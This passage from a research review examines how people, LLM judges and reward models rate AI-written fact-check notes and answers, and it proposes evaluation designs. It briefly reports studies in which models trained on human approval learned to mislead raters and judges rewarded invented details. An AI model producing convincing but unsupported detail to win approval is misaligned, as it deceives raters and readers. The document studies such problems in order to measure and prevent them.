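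The difficulty of spotting false claims is probably the finding that applies best to notes. People missed errors in conversations that lasted many minutes, and a reader who glances at a note has less time to notice one. Readers and raters can open a note's links, though the health notes suggest that raters often miss a mismatch with the source. A note is also short enough for somebody to check every claim before publication, which would be much harder to do when an AI makes 37 claims in a live conversation.

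## What people and LLM judges reward in AI answers

Some websites show people two AI answers side by side and ask which they prefer. These sites have collected far more comparisons than any study of notes, although the answers are much longer than notes and few correct a false post. People tend to choose longer answers and answers with more citations, even when the citations don't support the claims. They also value accuracy, as far as they can judge it. LLM judges also favor longer answers, but added detail rarely misleads the stronger judges.

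### Citations that don't support the claim

On the website Search Arena, a user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed AI systems that can search the web, and votes for one. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,650 votes from March to May 2025, using a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for features of the answers, such as length and number of citations.

Answers with more citations won more often. On a rescaled measure of the difference between two answers, an answer one unit ahead in citations would win about 55% of the time against an otherwise equal one (coefficient 0.209). An answer one unit ahead in length would win about 58% of the time (0.334), but only 54% (0.156) for simple factual questions, which are the closest to fact-checking.

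Miroyan and colleagues then checked whether the citations supported the answers. For nearly 800 conversations, they had a language model split the answers into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect, perhaps because there were too few of them to measure an effect.

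Users therefore seem to give irrelevant citations almost as much credit as good ones. But these are correlations, and an answer with many citations usually makes many claims, so users may have liked its coverage rather than its links. A claim can also be true even when its citation is irrelevant, as with the health note that cited a general page on heart disease.

Another comparison comes closer to testing specificity. The researchers entered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a general arena, with and without web search, and hid the search version's links. Neither version had a clear advantage across 544 comparisons, but users preferred the search version for factual questions. On those questions, an LLM judge found exact dates, figures or similar details in 54% of the search version's answers and 41% of the other version's. That difference could be due to chance, and users may have preferred the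 search version because it was right more often.

### Experiments on citations and trust

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans AI-written answers to nine questions, on topics such as gun control and vaccines, and randomly varied whether the answers had references. People trusted the answers more when they had references, and it made no difference whether all the references were valid.

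However, the researchers made only one reference faulty in each of seven answers. They left the other two unchanged because they already contained made-up references. The result shows that people can miss one bad link among several, but not that they would trust an answer whose links were all useless.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested that more extreme case. In their study, 303 people asked their own questions and got answers of at most three sentences, roughly the length of a note. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some people got relevant links, while others got links chosen at random from other people's questions.

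People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. They trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant ones, yet they checked the links in only 10% of the answers that had any. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because they already had doubts.

The finding that five citations did no better than one seems to conflict with Search Arena, where answers with more citations tended to get more votes. But Search Arena's users saw two answers side by side, which makes a difference in the number of citations easier to notice, and the answers were much longer. For a short note that readers see alone, the experiment by Ding and colleagues is probably the better guide. Its result also fits the ratings on X, where having a link made a large difference and further links made a small one.

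### Preference and clinical safety

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts choose safer answers than the public does, using 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians compared AI answers to medical questions without knowing which model had written them. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score meant a clinically important failure.

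Some models that clinicians often preferred had high failure rates. The preference score in the table is a Bradley–Terry strength.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 (highest) | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 (lowest) | 15.7% | 35.4% |

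Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety. One of their figures gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the correlation calculated from their main table is close to zero (−0.06). Even with the lower figure, we can infer little about safety from the preference ranking. The models also faced different questions. Some, including GPT-4o, had to interpret heart traces, on which failures were very common, so some of the mismatch between preference and safety may come from the choice of questions.

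The individual votes show much closer agreement. For about 5,160 comparisons, the researchers had scores from the same clinician for both answers.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Same score | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

When clinicians gave the two answers different accuracy scores, they chose the one they scored as more accurate about 97% of the time (61.0 out of 63.1). This doesn't mean they always recognised the more accurate answer, because the same person made the choice and gave the scores. A clinician who missed an error would probably have been wrong in both, and liking an answer may also have raised its scores.

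Even when a vote agrees with the accuracy scores, it is weak evidence that the winning answer is safe, because both answers may be dangerous. In more than a third of comparisons, clinicians saw no difference in accuracy, so they must have chosen for another reason.

The researchers tried to identify those other reasons by predicting the votes from different sets of features. They measured how well each set predicted the votes with a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features don't help and approaches 1 as predictions become perfect. Accuracy and harmlessness together gave 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness gave 0.588. All the features together gave 0.731, so the two sets contain much of the same information.

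Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features. That label is questionable for completeness, since an answer that omits a drug interaction can harm a patient.

### How much accuracy, length and lists affect choice

The most detailed estimates come from *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026). The study used 115,396 votes cast in summer 2024 and in spring and summer 2025 on Arena, the general site that also hosts Search Arena. A language model scored every answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers estimated how each feature affected choice while holding the others constant.

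| Advantage over an otherwise similar answer | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Accuracy score of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| One standard deviation more numbered or bulleted lists | about 51% |

Accuracy had the largest effect. Users usually rejected badly wrong answers but were less sensitive to the difference between a good answer and a perfect one. By the model's estimate, 16% of users gave accuracy no weight.

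The effect of length looks large beside that of a perfect accuracy score partly because it is measured per standard deviation of length, which is a lot of text. The shortest tenth of the answers had up to about 81 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest tenth had at least about 1,700. If the lengths roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an increase of one standard deviation makes an answer more than three times as long.

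Notes can't vary that much in length. In Li and Bakker's trial on X, generated notes were about a third longer than human ones. If Arena's estimate applied to notes, that extra length would give them a win rate of only about 52%, so the trial's finding that length had no effect on ratings is unsurprising.

Lists had little effect on preferences once length and other formatting were held constant. This is weak evidence about enumerated corrections, because the researchers counted lists as a type of formatting, whatever they contained. A numbered list may contain instructions or opinions instead of examples. Note B on the Nobel Prize in Physics gives three examples in an ordinary sentence, which would not count as a list under that definition.

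The average also hides wide differences in taste. Answers with a table win slightly more often, but an estimated 42% of users prefer answers without one. Links had no clear effect on average, but users disagreed about them even more than about tables, and many strongly liked or disliked them.

The accuracy scores are also uncertain. When Fradkin and colleagues had a second model rescore a sample, its ratings of low, medium or high accuracy matched the first model's in an estimated 81% of cases. Random scoring errors would make accuracy seem less important to users than it is. If the scoring model overrated the accuracy of detailed answers, some of users' preference for detail would show up in the results as a preference for accuracy.

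### Adjusting a comparison for style

Analysts who want to remove the effect of style from a ranking can add a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = quality of A − quality of B + β × (style of A − style of B)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that A wins and the chance that it loses. "Style" can be any measured feature, such as the number of words or examples, and β is how much one more unit of it raises the log-odds. The adjusted ranking uses only the quality terms.

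Suppose two AI systems, A and B, write notes on the same posts. When their notes have the same number of examples, A wins 55% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.2. When A's notes have three more examples, A wins 69% of the time, a log-odds of 0.8. The model attributes the difference to the examples:

β = (0.8 − 0.2) / 3 = 0.2 per example

If the posts are split evenly between the two kinds, A's ordinary win rate is 62%. In the adjusted model, A has a quality advantage of 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% win rate.

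Whether 55% is a fairer figure depends on why raters liked the extra examples. If A padded its notes with irrelevant names, the adjustment correctly removes an undeserved advantage. But if A searched more thoroughly and found evidence from three more sources, its notes were better, and the adjustment penalises it for good research. The main weakness of adjusting for style is that the calculation is the same in both cases, so it also removes credit for specificity that makes the notes better.

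The number of examples must also vary for us to separate their effect from that of quality. If A always gave three more examples than B and won 69% of the time, we could infer only that the quality gap plus 3β equals 0.8. A quality gap of 0.8 with β at zero would fit the data as well as no quality gap with β at about 0.27. We would need other comparisons or an assumption to choose between them.

When Miroyan and colleagues adjusted for length, citations and source types at once, the competing systems' scores moved closer together. Style may have exaggerated the differences, or the better systems may have found more sources and deserved their lead. The researchers acknowledge that factuality and coverage may be related to the number of citations.

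A partial solution is to measure accuracy and include it as a separate term, as Fradkin and colleagues did. If the accuracy scores are good, the style term can no longer absorb the value of accuracy, but it can still absorb other kinds of quality. For example, Notes A and B on the Nobel Prize would both get a perfect accuracy score, so the model would attribute any advantage of Note B to style, even though its named winners are easier to check.

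### LLM judges and concrete detail

LLM judges can be biased towards long answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested for this bias by padding answers with repeated list items. Judges that correctly declared a tie between two identical answers could still prefer the padded version to the original.

*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) examined cases in which LLM judges had chosen the worse answer. Among other patterns, it found "concreteness bias", a tendency to give more credit to answers with figures, citations or technical terms. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that this bias can encourage AI systems to invent details, because a judge may reward a detail without checking it. People may have the same weakness. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed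 both human and LLM judges.

Naming a bias doesn't show how common it is. *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for biases automatically, lists both a "specificity bias" towards detailed answers and a "clarity bias" towards concise, less detailed answers in the same small model. Both may occur on different questions, but an analyst could use one or the other to explain almost any choice.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such features change a verdict. The researchers took pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one, then had a language model remove concrete details from the better answer and add some to the worse one. In one illustration, the worse answer includes the precise but false claim that 0.110 is "0.20 greater than 0.90". The researchers kept only the rewritten pairs in which a stronger model still preferred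 the original winner, which left 362 pairs for testing the effect of detail.

They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the rewriting. They did the same for citations and length.

| Judge | Verdicts changed by detail | Verdicts changed by citations | Verdicts changed by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 3.1% | 11.2% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 5.6% | 30.5% |
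| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.0% | 10.6% | 22.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.5% | 28.2% | 66.0% |

Detail rarely misled the strongest general models, but the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo got nearly half of its previously correct verdicts wrong. Some small models trained specifically as judges did even worse, with Auto-J 13B changing 75.1% of its correct verdicts and Prometheus 7B changing 68.6%. A developer who picks a model because it was built for judging may therefore get one that is more easily misled by detail.

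The true rates for strong judges may be higher, because the filtering step removed pairs that misled another strong model, and those pairs might have misled Claude as well. On the other hand, some of the changed verdicts were probably random rather than due to bias. Across all 12 types of bias in the study, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right.

### Why judges can also like vague answers

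Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that LLM judges and *reward models* chose vague answers more often than people did. Reward models score answers, and developers use those scores to train other AI systems. If these judges liked concrete details, we would expect them to dislike vague answers.

The researchers built counterfactual pairs for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For vagueness, they used the following steps:

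1. A language model answers a question.
2. It rewrites the answer to touch on more aspects of the topic without explaining any of them in detail.
3. It rewrites that version to go deeper into the most relevant aspect, at about the same length.

The test compares the results of the second and third steps, which are both rewrites. The original answer would make a poor comparison because a model also changes the wording and tone when it rewrites a text. Comparing two rewrites makes it more likely that vagueness is the main difference, but doesn't guarantee it, since a deeper answer also contains different facts.

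People and models then chose between the versions. The *skew* is how often a judge chose the version with more of the feature. The *miscalibration rate* is how often the judge's choice differed from the human majority's.

Skew and miscalibration rate can give different impressions. Suppose people choose the vague answer in three of ten pairs and a model chooses it in six, so the skews are 30% and 60%. If the model's six pairs include all three of the people's, they disagree on three pairs and the miscalibration rate is 30%. If none of those pairs overlap, they disagree on nine and the rate is 90%.

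The four reward models chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with most human raters in more than half of them. They chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the one with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. The three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose vague answers more often than people did.

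The human ratings for vagueness are weak evidence. The researchers recruited online raters for the other features, but they rated the 100 vagueness pairs themselves because the questions, mostly about language-processing research, required expert knowledge. These three specialists, who had also designed the test, may have been unusually keen on technical depth, and a newcomer might reasonably have preferred a broad overview.

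The findings on concreteness and vagueness are compatible, because the "vague" answers in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues make many broad points. In the example they print, the vague answer covers eight aspects of a research topic under separate headings, while the specific one explains fewer in more depth. A judge that favors signs of thoroughness could reward exact figures in one test and the number of topics in the other.

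For the post about women and the Nobel Prize in Physics, a vague note in this sense might be "Women have won for theory and for experiments, in different eras and in several countries." A specific note of similar length might be "Donna Strickland shared the 2018 prize for a way of producing intense, very short laser pulses." The vague note is broader, but the specific one gives readers a name to look up. Note B is both broad and specific because it names three winners from different periods. The vagueness test therefore can't show whether judges would prefer Note B to the abstract Note A.

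Claude 3.7 Sonnet was tested in both studies. Added detail almost never changed its correct verdicts, but the model was among the judges that favoured vague answers more than people did. For a strong judge, a broad answer that seems complete may now be a bigger risk than a false figure. This would be hard to detect from a single helpfulness score. Similarly, GitSearch's judge gave two systems almost equal scores although people clearly preferred one.

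### Training on human approval

A preference does more damage when developers train AI systems to satisfy it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo warned in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) that people notice fewer factual errors in assertive answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and found that people became more likely to accept the models' wrong answers, even though the models had not become more accurate.

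A later study by Fradkin and colleagues suggests that people don't like assertiveness for its own sake. Assertive answers won slightly less often than otherwise similar ones, and so did tentative answers. This doesn't contradict the 2023 finding, which was about spotting errors. If an assertive tone hides mistakes, it should help inaccurate answers most, but Fradkin and colleagues didn't estimate the effect for those answers separately.

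Bharadwaj and colleagues show how a reward model can exaggerate a human preference. They examined 2,500 of the human choices used to train their reward models. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose that one 54.4% of the time. In the counterfactual pairs, structure, jargon and the other features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The models seem to have learned to treat features that often accompany good answers as signs of quality in themselves.

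The researchers then tried to correct this with more training. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, added that feature to the answer people had rejected, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting it. Afterward, the models chose vague answers 29.8 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with human raters on vagueness fell by 22.7 points. Their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

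The extra training may have overcorrected the reward models on structure. Before it, they chose structured answers about as often as people did, nearly nine times in ten, so there was little to correct. Afterward, their choices differed from people's in 17.3% of pairs, up from 12.6%, though with so few pairs the change could be due to chance. Training against examples in notes carries the same risk. If every rejected note in the training data contains a list, the model may learn to reject lists that contain good evidence.

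## Designs that measure accuracy and persuasiveness separately

If a new version of an AI writer gets better ratings, the ratings alone can't show whether its notes have become more accurate, more convincing or both. To find out, researchers can have checkers verify every claim, have raters judge true and false notes written both as abstract corrections and as lists of examples, and ask readers what they believe after seeing a note. None of the evaluations of notes on X combined all three.

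### Checking each claim

Checkers shouldn't know who wrote a note or how raters scored it, because names can affect judgments. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,592 Americans. When people knew which model had written a fact-check, their reactions to Grok's split along party lines, but their reactions to those by Perplexity, an AI search engine, did not.

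With the names and scores removed, the checkers can work in four steps:

1. Split the note into separate claims, each understandable on its own.
2. Compare each claim with the cited sources, and mark it as supported, contradicted or not found.
3. Compare it with independent evidence, since a source can be wrong and a true claim can have a poor source.
4. Decide whether the true claims are enough to refute the post.

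GitSearch's LLM judge could not have done the second or third step. It had no web access, and Singh and colleagues used it to measure agreement with the supplied text rather than factual accuracy.

Language models are good at the first step, extracting claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers reviewed 410 claims a model extracted from 15 texts. All but one matched the original text, 13 were unclear on their own, and the model missed three claims.

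*DecMetrics* (2025) points out that a text's score also depends on how the checker splits it into claims. Suppose a note gives the correct years for Marie Curie's and Maria Goeppert Mayer's Nobel Prizes in Physics but puts Donna Strickland's in 2019, a year late. Two of three claims are correct (67%) if each winner counts as one claim, but five of six are correct (83%) if the win and its year count separately. Checkers should therefore choose one splitting rule in advance and use it for every note.

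### Precision and recall

Claim-level *precision* is the share of a note's claims that the evidence supports. *Recall* is the share of relevant facts that the note covers:

precision = supported claims / all claims in the note

recall = reference facts covered / all reference facts

Researchers should write the reference facts, a list of what a complete note would contain, before they see any notes. Many studies combine precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The table applies these measures to notes on the post about women and the Nobel Prize in Physics, using the five women who won it through 2023 as the reference facts.

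| Winners named in the note | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strickland | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Curie, Goeppert Mayer and Strickland | 100% | 60% | 0.75 |
| The same three and Lise Meitner, who never won | 75% | 60% | 0.67 |
| All five winners and Meitner | 83% | 100% | 0.91 |

Precision alone rewards saying little. A note whose only claim is that the Nobel Prize exists scores 100%. But the F1 score gives the top rank to a note that wrongly names someone as a winner.

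Recall also depends on what the researchers expect from a note. One counterexample refutes the post, so it seems harsh to give the note about Strickland only 20%. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, deal with this by weighting the facts. A language model rates each fact's relevance to the question and its importance to the topic from 1 to 5, and the researchers combine the ratings into a weight:

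weighted recall = total weight of the facts covered / total weight of all reference facts

For the Nobel post, "at least one woman has won" might have a weight of 1 and each winner a weight of 0.1, for a total of 1.5. The abstract Note A would then score 1/1.5, or 67%, and Note B, which names three winners, would score 1.3/1.5, or 87%. The weights are a matter of judgment, so researchers should publish them.

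Some older methods have no list of reference facts. According to *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025), the SAFE method sets a target number of supported facts and gives full recall to any text that reaches it. If the target for a note were five, any five true statements would earn full recall, including the prizewinners' birthplaces. The accuracy measure would then favor lists.

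Jafari and colleagues also show that extra claims can lower precision more than they raise recall. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every reference fact and GPT-4o-mini made 5.2. Gemini's recall was slightly higher (44.4% vs. 42.6%), but its precision was 10 points lower (28.6% vs. 38.6%).

Low precision doesn't necessarily mean most claims are false. In the same study, no model exceeded 14.1% precision on biographies, but most of the failed claims were missing from the retrieved evidence rather than contradicted by it. A report on notes should count missing and contradicted claims separately.

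### How often automatic checkers fail

A checker's most dangerous mistake is to pass a claim that the evidence doesn't support. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on long AI answers that people had labelled claim by claim. The paper's own system, also called EAVer, groups related claims and searches only when its confidence is low.

| Checker | Unsupported claims it passed | Average searches per text |
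|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 65.6% | 106.9 |
| FActScore | 47.4% | 35.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 42.1% | 0 |
| VeriFastScore | 36.3% | 15.6 |
| EAVer (best version) | 35.9% | 3.1 |

Even the best checker passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. Newer models with search may do better, and short notes may be easier to check than long answers, but a developer would need to test both possibilities before relying on them.

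An automatic checker can still save work if people review everything it flags, plus a random sample of what it passes to estimate how much it misses. If they find no errors in a random sample of 300 passed claims, the true error rate among passed claims is probably below 1%.

Human fact-checkers also disagree. On 100 posts that Renault and colleagues examined, they agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Those verdicts covered whole posts, and single claims should be easier, but at least two people should still check each claim independently, with a third to settle disagreements.

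A test set made up of posts with public notes contains too many easy claims. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) studied about 2,250 posts on vaccines and asked 382 people how hard the claims would be to check. Posts with harder claims were less likely to get a public note. Wack and colleagues think raters avoid the effort, although harder claims may also attract weaker notes. Researchers should therefore select posts by difficulty before they look at any ratings.

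### True and false notes in both forms

Claim-level checking measures accuracy, but not whether listing examples helps a false note win approval. To test that, researchers need true and false notes, each written in an abstract version and a version that lists examples. The notes below are invented for illustration. The first post says that the physicist John Bardeen never won a Nobel Prize, which is false, and the second says the same of Lise Meitner, which is true.

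| | Abstract | Enumerated |
|---|---|---|
| True note, on Bardeen | This is false. Bardeen won Nobel Prizes for his research in physics. | This is false. Bardeen won the physics prize in 1956 and 1972. |
| False note, on Meitner | This is false. Meitner won Nobel Prizes for her research in physics. | This is false. Meitner won the physics prize in 1945 and 1947. |

All four notes have 12 words and would cite the same list of laureates. They are also equally relevant, because each note, if true, would refute its post. One pair of posts isn't enough, since some raters will know Meitner's story and not Bardeen's. With dozens of posts, such differences should largely average out.

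Each rater should see only one version of a note, because the content of a second version would already be familiar. Researchers can divide the raters into groups and rotate the versions among them, so that every version gets ratings and every rater sees all four types across different notes.

It is best to test false conclusions and false examples separately. The notes on Meitner have a false conclusion, but raters who approve a list of genuine winners with her name added may have judged the list's conclusion correctly and missed the false example.

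### Sensitivity and readiness to approve

Suppose raters in such an experiment approve notes at these invented rates:

| | Abstract | Enumerated |
|---|---|---|
| True notes approved | 60% | 80% |
| False notes approved | 30% | 50% |

Listing examples raises approval by 20 percentage points whether the note is true or false. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates two possible effects of listing examples. Examples could change raters' *sensitivity*, or d′ ("d-prime"), which is how well they tell true notes from false ones, or their *criterion*, c, which is how reluctant they are to approve any note.

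Both measures use z-scores. The z-score of a percentage is the point on a standard normal curve with that percentage of the area to its left, so 50% has a z-score of 0 and 80% has one of 0.84. If H is the share of true notes approved and F the share of false notes approved, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A d′ of 0 means that raters can't tell true notes from false ones at all. A positive c means that they lean towards rejecting notes, and a negative c that they lean towards approving them. For the invented results:

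| | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Enumerated | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 | −0.42 |

Sensitivity (d′) hardly changes, while the criterion (c) falls by 0.56. The examples mainly made raters more willing to approve notes, not better able to tell true notes from false ones. If raters had approved 80% of true enumerated notes and only 20% of false ones, d′ would have risen to 1.68 and c would have been 0, close to its original value, which would be evidence that examples help raters judge accuracy.

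It isn't always bad for raters to approve notes more readily. Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 notes are false. At the rates above, raters would approve 540 true and 30 false notes in abstract form, or 720 true and 50 false notes in enumerated form. The false share of approved notes would rise only from 5.3% to 6.5%. Whether 180 more true notes are worth 20 more false ones depends on how much harm the false ones do.

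The criterion doesn't explain why raters approve more notes, either. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* by simulating an optical illusion in which the tails on a line make it look 13% longer or shorter. The simulated observers never changed their rule for calling a line long, yet c changed and d′ did not. Similarly, examples might lower raters' standards, or they might make every note seem truer while the standards stay the same, and the approval rates would be identical in both cases.

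Small experiments can't show that sensitivity (d′) is unchanged. The variance of a z-score from n independent ratings is about p(1 − p)/(n × φ²), where p is the approval rate and φ is the height of the normal curve at that z-score. With 200 ratings of each of the four types of note, the 95% interval would be about −0.30 to 0.43 for the change in d′ and −0.74 to −0.37 for the change in c, which excludes zero. Narrowing the interval for d′ to ±0.1 would take about 2,700 ratings of each type.

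If raters approve none or all of the notes of one type, the z-score is infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a common correction, which replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of ratings. With 20 ratings and no approvals, the rate becomes 2.5%.

A regression can estimate all of this at once while allowing for lenient raters and unusual posts. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis, uses a model of this kind for news headlines, with separate effects for each participant and headline. For notes, researchers could use a probit regression, which predicts the z-score of approval:

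z(approval) = b₀ + b₁ × truth + b₂ × form + b₃ × (truth × form) + rater effect + post effect

If truth is +½ for true notes and −½ for false ones, and form is 1 for enumerated notes and 0 for abstract ones, then b₁ is d′ for abstract notes. When a note lists examples, d′ changes by b₃ and c falls by b₂. Without the rater and post effects, the invented results give 0.78, 0.06 and 0.56.

### Claims that examples can't settle

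Raters have a good reason to value examples in the Bardeen case, so the experiment should also include posts about rates and trends, where hand-picked examples prove nothing. For the earlier post about late flights, one note could give the airline's overall punctuality figure and another could list four punctual flights.

Suppose listing examples raises approval by 20 points for notes on posts that claim something never happens. If it has no effect for notes on posts about rates, raters are probably responding to the quality of the evidence. If it raises approval by 20 points there too, they are probably responding to the form of the note. A single average over both kinds of post would hide this difference.

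Raters should also answer separate questions about whether everything in the note is true, whether the note refutes the post, and whether they would approve it. If one person answers all three, how much they like the note can affect every answer, as may have happened in the GitSearch evaluation. It is safer to assign the questions to different people.

### Quick ratings and ratings after opening the sources

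A rater who hasn't opened a note's links can judge only how plausible it seems. To measure how checking sources changes ratings, researchers can randomly assign some people to rate notes as they normally would and others to open the sources first. Just telling the second group to check probably won't be enough, since participants in the study by Ding and colleagues opened links in only a tenth of the answers that had them. Researchers could require that group to copy the sentence from the source that supports or contradicts the note.

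If examples raise approval only in the group that rates quickly, raters were using them as a substitute for checking. If examples also raise approval of true notes among people who have read the sources, raters may find those notes more useful. Both groups must rate every note they receive, or people will skip the hard ones.

An AI summary cannot safely replace its source. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues compared AI explanations with search engines in experiments with 80 crowdworkers. The explanations made checking more efficient, except when the model was convincingly wrong.

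Invented subjects allow an even stricter test. Suppose a note says that a fictional town closed libraries in 2016, 2019 and 2022. Half of the raters see it with a link to council records that confirm the closures, and the rest see it with a link to records that show the libraries stayed open. The true and false notes have exactly the same words, so raters who don't open the link can't tell them apart. Their d′ should be zero apart from chance, and any extra approval they give for the listed years can't be a response to accuracy. If raters who open the link have a much higher d′, the improvement comes from reading the source.

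### What readers believe afterwards

Raters and readers are different people with different tasks, so an evaluation also needs to measure readers' beliefs. It must include true posts, because a note that makes people distrust everything would look successful if all the posts were false. The usual measure of discernment is

discernment = share of true posts believed − share of false posts believed

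*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), an early study of AI fact-checks, shows why both kinds of post matter. The 2,159 American participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some saw fact-checks by humans, and a control group saw none. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the others said whether they would share it.

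ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but only three of the 20 true ones. It called four true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. Among the people asked about belief, those who always saw its fact-checks had a discernment score 4.5 points below the control group's, with an interval from −10.0 to 0.9. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly by raising belief in true headlines by 15.6 points. An experiment with only false headlines would not have shown ChatGPT's main weakness, which was identifying true headlines, or most of the benefit of the human fact-checks.

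The average also does not show the harm from particular mistakes. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in false headlines for which it gave an uncertain answer rose by 9.1 points.

Newer systems do much better. Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had 705 Americans discuss headlines with chatbots based on GPT-5.1, which could search the web. The chatbots had a left-wing or right-wing slant, but still labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly. Participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5 before and after the conversation.

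| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a correct one raised it. If a chatbot labelled 85% of true headlines correctly and called the rest false, the first study's figures would give an average gain in trust of 0.65 points (0.85 × 0.93 − 0.15 × 0.96). This gain would look like a clear success even though 15% of the verdicts would have misled people. Researchers should therefore report the effects of correct and incorrect notes separately, then weight them by how often a system produces each kind.

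He and colleagues did not assign the wrong verdicts at random, so the headlines that the chatbots misjudged may have been unusual. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from being asked again. A trial of notes can avoid both problems by randomly showing each post with no note, an abstract note or an enumerated note. Some notes on true posts should be mistaken corrections, since AI writers sometimes produce those.

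The way people use a rating scale can also distort measures of discernment. Researchers often ask people to rate posts from 1 to 7, then subtract the average rating for false posts from the average for true ones. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) modelled people who were equally good at telling true from false but used the scale differently. The difference was 1.00 when these people used the whole scale and 2.18 when they gave mostly 1s and 7s. A note that only made readers' ratings more extreme could therefore seem to have doubled their discernment.

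Higham and colleagues recommend the *area under the ROC curve* instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true post gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discernment. This measure varied by only 0.019 across the three ways of using the scale that they modelled.

Beliefs can also fade or rebound, so readers should answer again later without the notes. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, people rated 18 true and 18 false headlines, some with "true" and "false" tags, and rated the same headlines a week later without tags. If a developer claims that notes teach people to spot false posts, the later test also needs new posts. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with AI lowered belief in false stories but built no lasting skill in recognising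 them.

### How many comparisons to collect

Before a study begins, researchers should calculate how many comparisons they need to detect the smallest effect that matters. Suppose the true win rate of enumerated notes is 55%. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, the required number is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780

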